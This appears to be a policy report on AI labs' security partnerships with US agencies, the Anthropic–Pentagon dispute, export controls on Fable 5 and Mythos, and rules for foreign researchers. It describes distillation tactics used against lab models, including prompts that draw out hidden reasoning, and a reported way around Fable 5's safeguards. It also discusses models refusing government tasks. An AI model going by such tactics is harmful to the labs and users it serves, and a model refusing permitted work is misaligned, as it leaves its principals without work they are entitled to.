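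A lab that suspects someone can search its own systems, dismiss the person and sue. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking trade secrets before he left for OpenAI. Only the state can seek a prison sentence, put a suspected foreign agent under surveillance or get a warrant to search a suspect's home. Federal prosecutors indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in 2024 over stolen AI trade secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. The conviction may deter other employees, but it came years after he copied the files. The case also didn't require a partnership, since prosecutors can act for any victim.

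### Copying by Chinese firms

Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, is the best public test of what the government adds, because both it and the labs have published what they know. The labs found it first. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported campaigns by Chinese AI firms. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its models, made through over 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Senate testimony by Toner (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Google said it had also disrupted attempts by researchers and companies around the world.

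Stopping the copying was harder. Labs tightened access after DeepSeek's early campaigns, but Chinese users kept getting in through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries, according to a House committee report described by ASIS International, a security industry association.

On September 8, 2026, NSA (2026) announced a joint advisory with the FBI and CISA on the campaigns. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the copying dates back to at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. They also said distillation was the core of these firms' development strategy.

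The advisory describes how the firms created fraudulent accounts and sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that strip out identifying data. When a lab blocked one route, the firms' systems automatically switched to another, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to draw out reasoning that the lab meant to keep hidden.

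An agency that sees several labs' records can catch a campaign that each lab would miss. Suppose each of three labs investigates any customer network that sends more than a million suspicious queries a month. A firm that sends 600,000 to each lab would escape investigation, despite sending 1.8 million in total. The labs could also pool their records without the government, through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group in which leading labs already share threat information. Smaller developers outside the forum probably gained more from the advisory than its members did. According to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the advisory covers several tactics missing from ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems.

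The agencies also judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Such awareness matters to anyone deciding on sanctions, and a lab would struggle to establish it from its own records. Awareness does not mean that Beijing directed the firms. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

The agencies' suggestion that labs subtly change the answers they give suspected copiers, without telling them, could cause trouble for labs. The Next Web objected that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. An advisory also gives a lab no legal protection if that customer sues.

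Governments can also apply diplomatic pressure, which a lab can't. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mainly Chinese groups of copying American AI technology on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with American AI companies and explore ways to hold the foreign firms accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The State Department then sent a cable accusing Chinese firms by name, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Commentators at Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry China's labs and considered export controls on chips a stronger tool. A commentary in Just Security urged officials to use their existing legal powers in escalating steps.

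Labs do not control how hard the government pursues their complaints. Axios noted that the April accusation could complicate Trump's planned trip to Beijing, and a president may drop a lab's complaint to get a trade deal. The agencies' September advisory came seven months after the labs' reports, and no public data show that it reduced the copying.

The best-documented government help is the set of warning signs behind Anthropic's nuclear weapons filter. The filter makes Claude harder to misuse but does not protect the model's weights. No public account describes a government warning that stopped a theft of weights, though labs and governments would both have reason to keep such a warning secret.

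### How voluntary help compares with rules

Mitch and colleagues also compared seven American regimes that make firms protect sensitive data or facilities. The regimes cover chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the power grid, health records, payment cards, classified contracts and unclassified defense information. They found that each regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it.

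Weakness in any of these causes problems. The power industry's reliability rules were once voluntary, and some companies did not fully follow them until Congress made them enforceable in 2005. The health department had 30% fewer medical privacy investigators in 2023 than in 2010, although complaints and breaches had risen sharply. Some of the scanning tools used to certify payment card security missed known flaws, so firms with serious weaknesses passed.

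The researchers then rated four approaches for AI developers.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards set by law | High | High | High |
| Approval required to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Low |

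These ratings are the researchers' judgments. They had too little data on breaches to say which existing regimes work best, and they interviewed few current lab employees. Still, their reason for the low rating is persuasive. A lab that slows down to improve its security may lose ground to one that doesn't. A voluntary partnership leaves that disadvantage in place, while a common standard reduces it because rivals have to meet the same requirements.

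For governments that choose the voluntary route anyway, the researchers recommended first asking labs what information they need. They also proposed a single federal contact, faster release of intelligence, government security tests and help with vetting. The June 2026 directive covers much of this but gives the work to four senior officials instead of one contact.

### When joining pays

A lab can compare these gains with the risk that its partner will use the relationship against it. For example, an agency that learned about a lab's weaknesses while helping to fix them could report them to officials who wanted to restrict the lab's products.

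Let Δp be the fall in the yearly chance of theft, L the lab's loss from a theft and C the yearly cost of taking part. Let q be the yearly chance that the government uses the tie against the lab, and H the lab's resulting loss. (Earlier, H stood for the harm that a theft does to everyone else.) Joining pays if

Δp × L > C + q × H.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a partnership cuts the chance of theft from 5% to 4% a year, a theft would cost the lab $10 billion, taking part costs $30 million a year, and H is $2 billion. The lower risk is worth 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year. Subtracting the cost of taking part leaves $70 million, which is 3.5% of H. The lab should join only if it thinks q is below 3.5%, or about one chance in 29, each year.

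The limit moves a great deal when one input changes.

| Change to the example | Joining pays if q is below |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| Theft risk falls only to 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Theft risk falls to 3% | 8.5% |
| A theft would cost $5 billion | 1.0% |
| Taking part costs $60 million | 2.0% |
| H is $1 billion | 7.0% |
| H is $4 billion | 1.75% |

If the risk falls by less than 0.3 percentage points, joining never pays in this example, however trustworthy the government is.

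The reduction in risk is the hardest input to estimate because nobody knows the starting risk. RAND warned that most advanced hacking operations go undiscovered for years, so a lab with no known theft may have missed one. In the Pentagon's 2011 pilot, 2 of 52 incidents were detected using NSA data. If government help cut risk only by that proportion, the reduction would be about 0.2 percentage points, too little to cover the costs. Better vetting or a warning about a specific plot could achieve much more. Some ties could also add risk. Jacob Wentz found in an analysis for CSIS that joint work between AI companies and the national laboratories gives hackers more places to break in.

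The loss from theft depends partly on the lab's lead. In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. If each month of lead were worth $1 billion to a lab, a theft that erased all seven would cost $7 billion, and the limit on q would be 2%. With a three-month lead, the loss would be $3 billion, and the gain from joining would barely cover the $30 million in costs. Distillation also shrinks the lead, so a lab that can't stop it would lose less from theft.

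q should include only the risk of hostile treatment that joining adds. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 under export-control powers that apply with or without a partnership. If the yearly chance of hostile treatment were 5% for a partner and 3% for a lab that declined, q would be 2%, and joining would be worthwhile in the original example. If hostile treatment were more likely for labs that declined, q would be negative.

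The formula also leaves out the harm a theft would do to the rest of the country. A government could therefore reasonably want a lab to join even if joining would leave the lab worse off, and it could justify offering much more than free advice.

A lab can also run the calculation separately for each kind of help. A free filtering service that cost $1 million a year to manage and reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10 million a year, so it would pay as long as it raised the yearly chance of a $2 billion loss by less than 0.45 percentage points. Giving an agency's testers months inside the lab's network might reduce the risk by much more, but the testers would also learn where the lab's defenses are weakest.

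## How partnership affects a lab's independence

An independent lab can set limits on how customers use its models, choose when to release them, criticize government policy in public, and stop working with a government without suffering for it. No lab is fully independent, since every company must obey the law and persuade customers to accept its terms. A partnership reduces a lab's independence only if officials can put more pressure on it than on a lab without one.

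That comparison is hard to make, because nobody can observe the same lab with and without a partnership. Three disputes in 2026 still give some idea of where the pressure came from. One was over the limits Anthropic placed on military use of its models, and the other two were over the release of new models by Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Anthropic's use limits

Anthropic had close ties to the Pentagon before they fell out. The Defense Department cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the military to use Anthropic's Claude models for offensive hacking and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of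 Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or switch the model off.

In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining limits but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave him three days to accept. Otherwise Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without limits. The act lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

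Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In March the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. According to the law firm Jones Walker, one of them, passed in 2018, applies to all federal procurement, and challenges to designations under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, which ruled differently.

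| | Military procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply chain security law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Must the company act with hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Ruling | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside on August 27 | A panel upheld the designation, 2–1, on September 25 |

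The rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. The D.C. Circuit's majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had already argued that the designations were distinct actions.

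The judges also considered different stages of a model's development and use. Lin found that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and that the military tests each new version first. The majority considered the next version, which Anthropic would train. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, had said at the hearing that AI "three months from now will be totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Both points are right, because a company that cannot reach an installed model can still shape the next version its customer receives.

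On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

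Anthropic's sales to the Pentagon led to this dispute. The department wanted different terms for a product it was buying, so a lab that sold it nothing would not have faced the same dispute. The clearance and vetting did not cause the dispute, but they did not protect Anthropic from it either.

Security cooperation may have helped Anthropic afterward. In April officials began discussing joint work on its Mythos model, and the NSA began using it. Lin counted this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. While the Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic as a supplier, the company also told the government about weaknesses it had found in cryptography. A company can apparently lose a department's business and still work with it on security.

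### Criticizing the government and leaving

Anthropic also argued its case in public. Amodei published an essay in January on AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons and gave a newspaper interview in February. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo behind the designation, listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

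To win a free speech claim, a company must show that it said something the First Amendment protects, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same anyway. Lin found that the government had not proved this. The two limits had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public. The government imposed the punishment the day after Amodei's public refusal.

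The government replied that it would have acted even if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that, finding that the department had excluded the company over a contract term and not over its support for regulating AI. However, the majority was judging a narrower action than the order to every agency in the government. A refused term is a plausible reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, but it hardly explains the wider order, which, as Lin observed in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

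When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no. A lab that sells to the government can take that as a warning, whichever court's ruling stands.

Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move from Anthropic to another supplier, but Hegseth threatened to compel the company to stay. Trump demanded its help during a six-month phase-out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not cooperate. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the measures meant for them.

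Those figures are Anthropic's own, and Lin blocked the measures in March before anyone could test the figures. They are still the best public estimate of what hostile treatment might cost a lab. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time the ban began, so the department could replace Anthropic quickly. A lab has more difficulty defending a use limit when a rival is willing to sell without it.

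### The June export-control letter

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards, on June 9, 2026. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it took both models offline for everyone.

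Amazon, not the government's testers, raised the alarm. One of its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and its chief executive told officials, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia could use the models. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

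The order's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department said that using software over the internet, without receiving the technology itself, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power to control such use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic itself negotiated, and its technical staff met officials almost every day.

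On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He withdrew the letter altogether on June 30, 18 days after sending it.

The testing came before this pressure but does not seem to have caused it, since Commerce's export powers do not depend on a partnership. The earlier approval did not protect Anthropic either, which is partly reasonable because a newly discovered weakness is new evidence. But the arrangement did not require officials to raise the problem with the company and wait for an answer before restricting the model.

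Established contacts may have shortened the dispute, though urgency alone could explain the daily meetings, since nobody could use the two models. Reddie suggests that the worldwide shutdown may also have helped Anthropic politically by showing every customer the consequences of the order.

### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos. It had shown officials what the models could do and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with officials. In a statement quoted by Mayer Brown, the company called this a "short-term step" and the best route to a wider release within weeks. Executive Order 14409 had already promised a voluntary testing process, but officials had not yet built it.

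Partnership probably did contribute here, since the preview gave officials something specific to ask about before the launch. But the request also came two weeks after Commerce had cut off a rival's models. A lab in that position would rationally agree if the delay costs less than a shutdown would, multiplied by the probability of a shutdown. If a staged release costs $100 million and a shutdown would cost $1 billion, the lab should agree once it thinks a shutdown is more than 10% likely. The letter to Anthropic raised that probability for every lab.

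OpenAI fared better than Anthropic. Its chosen partners could use the new models at once, while Anthropic's customers lost two models they had already begun to use. Cooperation does not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic had cooperated too, and it had already quarreled with the administration over the Pentagon contract.

### Phone companies and the NSA

Among private firms, telecommunications companies have the longest record of helping the NSA. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the agency to collect some communications without the warrants that the law normally required. Phone companies gave it access, relying on letters from the government assuring them that the program was lawful. *The New York Times* revealed part of the program in December 2005, and customers brought dozens of lawsuits. Congress ended the lawsuits in 2008 by giving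 the companies retroactive immunity, but no AI lab could count on similar protection.

Qwest, a Denver phone company, refused. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, thought NSA's request was illegal without court approval. He later claimed that the agency had punished Qwest by withholding a valuable contract. He made this claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, of which a jury convicted him in 2007, and no court ever decided whether the claim was true. Qwest's refusal shows that a company could say no to NSA and stay in business, but not how the refusal affected Qwest. Anthropic's case is better evidence of retaliation because officials announced their reasons on social media.

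In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about how the agency collected data from American technology companies. The law had compelled much of the companies' cooperation. Yahoo, for instance, challenged an order before a secret court in 2008 and lost, after the government sought fines of $250,000 a day. Foreign customers had little reason to distinguish companies that had cooperated willingly from those that had been forced to. Germany's government decided in 2014 to drop Verizon as a network provider, and Cisco acknowledged that the revelations had affected its business in China. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast in 2013 that American cloud companies would lose $22 billion to $35 billion in sales over three years.

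The large American cloud companies kept growing quickly, so any loss took the form of slower growth, which is hard to measure. The legal consequences are easier to see. In 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down the main agreement under which companies sent Europeans' data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance. An AI lab with many foreign customers faces a similar risk from a partnership with NSA, even a purely defensive one, because those customers cannot see what the lab and the agency share with each other.

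### When pressure becomes unlawful

Officials may ask, argue and persuade, but the First Amendment bars them from threatening a company to suppress speech. Three Supreme Court decisions define most of this limit.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered harmful to young people. The notices thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and mentioned that the commission could recommend prosecution. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done in response. The Supreme Court held that this was an informal system of censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban books.

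In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's chief insurance regulator of telling insurers that she would overlook other violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit proceed. In such cases, courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Lin relied on the decision when she rejected the Pentagon's argument that a business dispute cannot involve speech.

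Such a claim failed a month later in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Two states and several social media users said that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Court ruled that they could not sue. A plaintiff has to connect a particular official's pressure to a particular result, and the platforms had their own reasons for moderating and had often acted before officials contacted them.

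| Event in 2026 | Did officials name a consequence? | Was speech at stake? |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic | Yes, with a deadline | Yes, if public criticism was a motive |
| The export-control letter | Yes, civil and criminal penalties | Unsettled |
| The request to stage GPT-5.6 | None reported | Unsettled |
| The reported request to pause cryptography research | None reported | Yes, if it stopped publication |

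Access to a model may not count as speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects published encryption code, but a lab that gives users access to a model on its own servers isn't publishing code. Without a speech claim, the lab would have to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers.

A lab that has complied would also struggle to show coercion. OpenAI described its staged release as a sensible step, and a court would probably believe it. *Murthy* makes it even harder for anyone else to sue, such as a customer who had to wait. The law therefore best protects a lab that refuses openly and keeps its correspondence, roughly as Anthropic did.

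Courts give the government more latitude as a customer than as a regulator, letting agencies weigh their own needs against a contractor's speech when ending a contract. Judge Lin held that this allowance did not apply to Anthropic's case because Defense Secretary Hegseth had tried to stop private companies from dealing with each other. She added that Anthropic would have won even if it had.

### The government's case

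The Pentagon's argument applies even if Anthropic means no harm. The D.C. Circuit's majority assumed that the company had "noble intentions" and held that the 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The risk is that a supplier's restriction stops a military system from working when it is needed. Suppose a naval command uses Claude to sort radar contacts, and a new version, trained to be more cautious about weapons, declines to rank them during an attack. The crew would be in the same danger whether the cause was sabotage or a sincere ethical rule.

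Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the military to call for permission if it needed an exception to a limit. An officer would dislike that arrangement with any supplier. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court noted that Claude's restrictions had also blocked tasks for government users more than once. The incident that Lin examined was less alarming, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

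Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful military uses. His organization, the America First Policy Institute, generally supports the administration. But a Lawfare commentary that found serious legal flaws in the designation also acknowledged some concerns about Claude's reliability as a military product.

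According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government can decline to buy a model that does not meet its needs. This argument is incomplete because contractors build Claude into products that the Pentagon buys. The majority thought Hegseth could make a "clean break" without tracing every such use. That reasoning can justify keeping Claude out of military systems, but not Hegseth's wider announcement, which would have barred a missile maker from using Claude to answer customers' e-mails.

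The argument for having NSA help test models is based on its skill. NSA breaks codes and attacks foreign networks, so it can judge whether a new attack devised by a model would work against a well-defended target, or whether a mathematical result threatens a cipher in use. No civilian agency has comparable experience. CAISI knows more about AI models but has a small staff.

NSA could lend that expertise without controlling the relationship with the lab, as the nuclear weapons agency did when it helped with Anthropic's nuclear filter. NSA could write the classified hacking tests while CAISI ran them and dealt with the lab. But CAISI's staff might not be able to explain a result that depended on secrets they had not seen.

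### Safeguards a lab could ask for

Written use limits are the most obvious protection, and Anthropic had them. They gave the company a clear record to show a judge, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling has made them risky for military suppliers. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, similarly objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling treats openly agreed license terms like hostile acts. Its point holds for any supplier whose product enforces a restriction, though how often the Pentagon will use its power to designate suppliers is unknown.

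A lab in a security partnership may benefit from limits on how the government uses what it learns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 forbids officials to regulate a company's lawful activities on the basis of the threat indicators it shares. A lab could ask for the same promise to cover test results and what government hackers find when they test its network's security. Officials would probably insist on an exception for serious dangers, and the lab should then ask them to define "serious" in advance.

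An agreement that lets a lab leave should specify how long the lab must keep helping, what happens to the information each side holds, and that leaving will not count against the lab in other dealings. The Pentagon's threat-sharing program comes close, since members can withdraw at any time and membership is not supposed to affect contracts. Exit terms protect a lab from its partner but not from the rest of the government. They would not have stopped the export-control letter, because an agency generally cannot sign away powers that Congress has given it.

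Published thresholds would help labs plan release dates. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could list the technical features that concern it in the export-control category for new technologies, so that every developer could tell whether its models had them. The department could keep its test questions secret and still publish which kinds of ability count and how long a review may take. It could also publish what evidence would reopen a decision after release, which would have mattered most to Anthropic in June.

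A deeper change would separate the officials who defend networks from those who break into them. After Snowden's disclosures, a panel appointed by President Barack Obama recommended moving NSA's defensive work into a separate agency. Obama did not do so, and in 2016 NSA instead combined its offensive and defensive branches, reasoning that people who attack networks know best how to defend them. A company that reports an unfixed flaw to NSA must therefore trust the agency not to exploit it, which is a significant concern for a lab that finds thousands of flaws.

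### The British arrangement

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies and helps them after cyberattacks, has been part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, since it opened in 2016. The AI Security Institute instead belongs to the science and technology ministry, so a lab can let it examine an unreleased model without dealing directly with a spy agency. The institute does work with intelligence officials on some risks.

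The cyber center is part of GCHQ, and it makes up for this partly through promises about information. In 2023 it agreed with Britain's data protection regulator that it would not pass on what a company had told it about an attack without first seeking the company's consent. GCHQ has also published how it decides whether to report a software flaw or keep it for spying, and the center's chief executive plays a leading part in those decisions. Outsiders cannot check individual decisions, so the value of these promises depends on the center's reputation. An American lab would get less reassurance from NSA, because NSA has no equally well-known public arm separate from its intelligence work.

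Although the institute is housed separately, the US administration for a time asked American labs to withhold unreleased models from it. The British government can also compel companies to cooperate. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British customers in February 2025, after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access to their data. The interior ministry issues such orders, so neither the institute nor the cyber center could have promised Apple that it wouldn't receive one.

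### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed replacing informal pressure with law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), there were three main proposals by early December 2026, and none had passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow.

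All three would reduce a lab's formal control over its release dates, and the MONITOR Act would reduce it most. But a lab under informal pressure has already lost some of that control. A federal regulator normally has to explain its decisions, and companies can challenge them under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which Lin found the Pentagon's designation "arbitrary and capricious". Officials could still call a lab privately, but a lab that had met the published requirements would be better placed to refuse.

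Placing the regulator in a civilian department would not guarantee restraint, since the Commerce Department sent the letter to Anthropic. A release law would also not settle whether a military supplier may keep limits on how the armed forces use its product. Congress would have to answer that in procurement law, perhaps by stating that a restriction both sides have openly agreed to is not a supply chain risk.

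The wording would matter a great deal. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on the ordinary dictionary meaning of "manipulate" in a law that Congress wrote with foreign saboteurs in mind. A phrase such as "dangerous model" would give a future regulator at least as much room for interpretation.

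## How partnership affects researchers

Either the lab or the government can end a partnership, but some of the duties it creates for employees last for life. For example, a Canadian mathematician might work on a visa at an American AI lab, using its models to look for weaknesses in ciphers. Sharing government secrets with the lab, or asking it to guard the lab's own, can affect whether she does this work, whether she publishes it, whom she tells and what she can offer her next employer.

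### Who may do the work

Only US citizens can hold a US security clearance. Executive Order 12968, signed in 1995, allows one exception. An agency with compelling reasons may give a foreigner with special expertise limited access to classified information for a particular project. That person may see only what the United States would release to their home government, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life.

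The rules for defense contractors are even narrower. Limited access goes no higher than the Secret level and excludes intelligence reports and communications security, which covers the government's own codes. The Canadian might therefore qualify for a secret engineering project but not for secret work in her own field.

Green card holders can't get a US security clearance, though immigrants who become citizens can apply. British vetting depends more on residence, usually five years in the country for the middle level of clearance and ten for the highest. However, GCHQ hires only British citizens.

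Under export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", as if the company had shipped it abroad. The regulation, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, treats the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency" as the destination. The separate rules on arms exports count every citizenship a person has ever held, so a Canadian who used to be a Chinese citizen counts as both Canadian and Chinese under those rules, but only as Canadian under the first.

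The deemed-export rule is milder than a clearance requirement because it does not apply to permanent residents of the United States. In a team of twelve with five citizens, three green-card holders and four visa holders, a deemed-export restriction could stop only the visa holders from working, while a clearance requirement could stop all seven non-citizens.

A company can apply for a license to share controlled technology with a foreign employee. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, exceptions let companies share some technology with citizens of partner countries without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. Under the arms-export rules, officials have a policy of refusing licenses for Chinese citizens.

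AI models make it harder to know when a release has happened. Model weights are probably technology in the legal sense, so giving a foreign engineer a copy would be a release. According to the Harvard essay, letting the engineer type questions into the model probably is not one, because the engineer never sees the weights or the code. But the model's answers can contain controlled information. A lab that tests whether a model can help design a weapon may release such information to whoever runs the test.

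Aerospace companies and chipmakers have long managed this risk with a technology control plan, which sets written rules on who may access what. Their logs record who opened a stored file. Just Security recommends that AI labs log employees' prompts and the model's answers, because a model can produce controlled information that no file contained. The Canadian would then work under closer surveillance than a colleague in a university mathematics department, even if she never handled anything secret.

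### The June letter and Anthropic's staff

Such rules can suddenly apply to a company's foreign employees, as happened at Anthropic on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department's letter covered them as well as the company's customers. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) described the affected staff as non-citizens, but the regulatory definition of a foreign person excludes green-card holders.

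Anthropic shut its foreign staff out of both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It had no quick way to restore their access, because the letter's legal basis was new and each application would have needed an individual decision. On June 26, Commerce's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown. The formal bar therefore lasted 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 for Fable 5. Anthropic has not said how many people the bar affected or what work stopped.

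The company negotiated the exemption, and its foreign employees depended on its success. They could not apply for licenses themselves, because the exporter has to apply.

Other labs feared similar orders. According to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued to the government that staying ahead depended on hiring the best people from anywhere. Just Security reports, citing The Information, that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at all US labs from the most advanced models. Industry objections kept that idea out of the June executive order. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the letter would send many Chinese-born researchers back to China. No published count yet shows whether he was right, and the restriction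 lasted only 18 days, which makes it a poor test of his prediction.

### What may be published

The NSA reportedly wants to see code-breaking results before others do, but this would not give it a veto. Researchers who get classified access, however, accept a stronger duty by contract.

Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon in 1977 without first submitting it to the agency. He had promised to do so in his employment agreement, and the promise still applied after he resigned. The government did not argue in court that the book contained secrets, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court made him give up all his profits from it because he had broken that promise.

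How much of their writing researchers must submit for government review before publishing depends on what classified information they can see. Everyone with a clearance signs a secrecy agreement that requires them to ask when they are unsure whether something is classified. People who see sensitive compartmented information, the category for intelligence sources and methods, sign a stricter agreement and must also submit any writing that might contain or relate to it. An engineer who attends one Secret briefing about hackers could publish most papers without asking anyone. A cryptographer who worked closely with NSA would probably sign the stricter agreement and have to submit papers on the subject for life.

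Reviews can be slow. Mark Fallon, a former military investigator, waited more than seven months for officials to clear his book on interrogation. He and four other former officials sued over the review system, and a federal appeals court rejected their challenge in 2021. Such a delay would hurt AI researchers more than most authors, because a paper held that long could describe systems no longer in use.

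A limit on publishing can also limit who may do the work. Export rules exempt basic research that its authors are free to publish. If a lab accepts a restriction on publishing a result, it loses that exemption until the restriction ends. If the work is in a controlled field, the lab may then need a license before a foreign colleague can continue it. A Canadian researcher could therefore lose her place on a project because of a publishing restriction that doesn't mention nationality.

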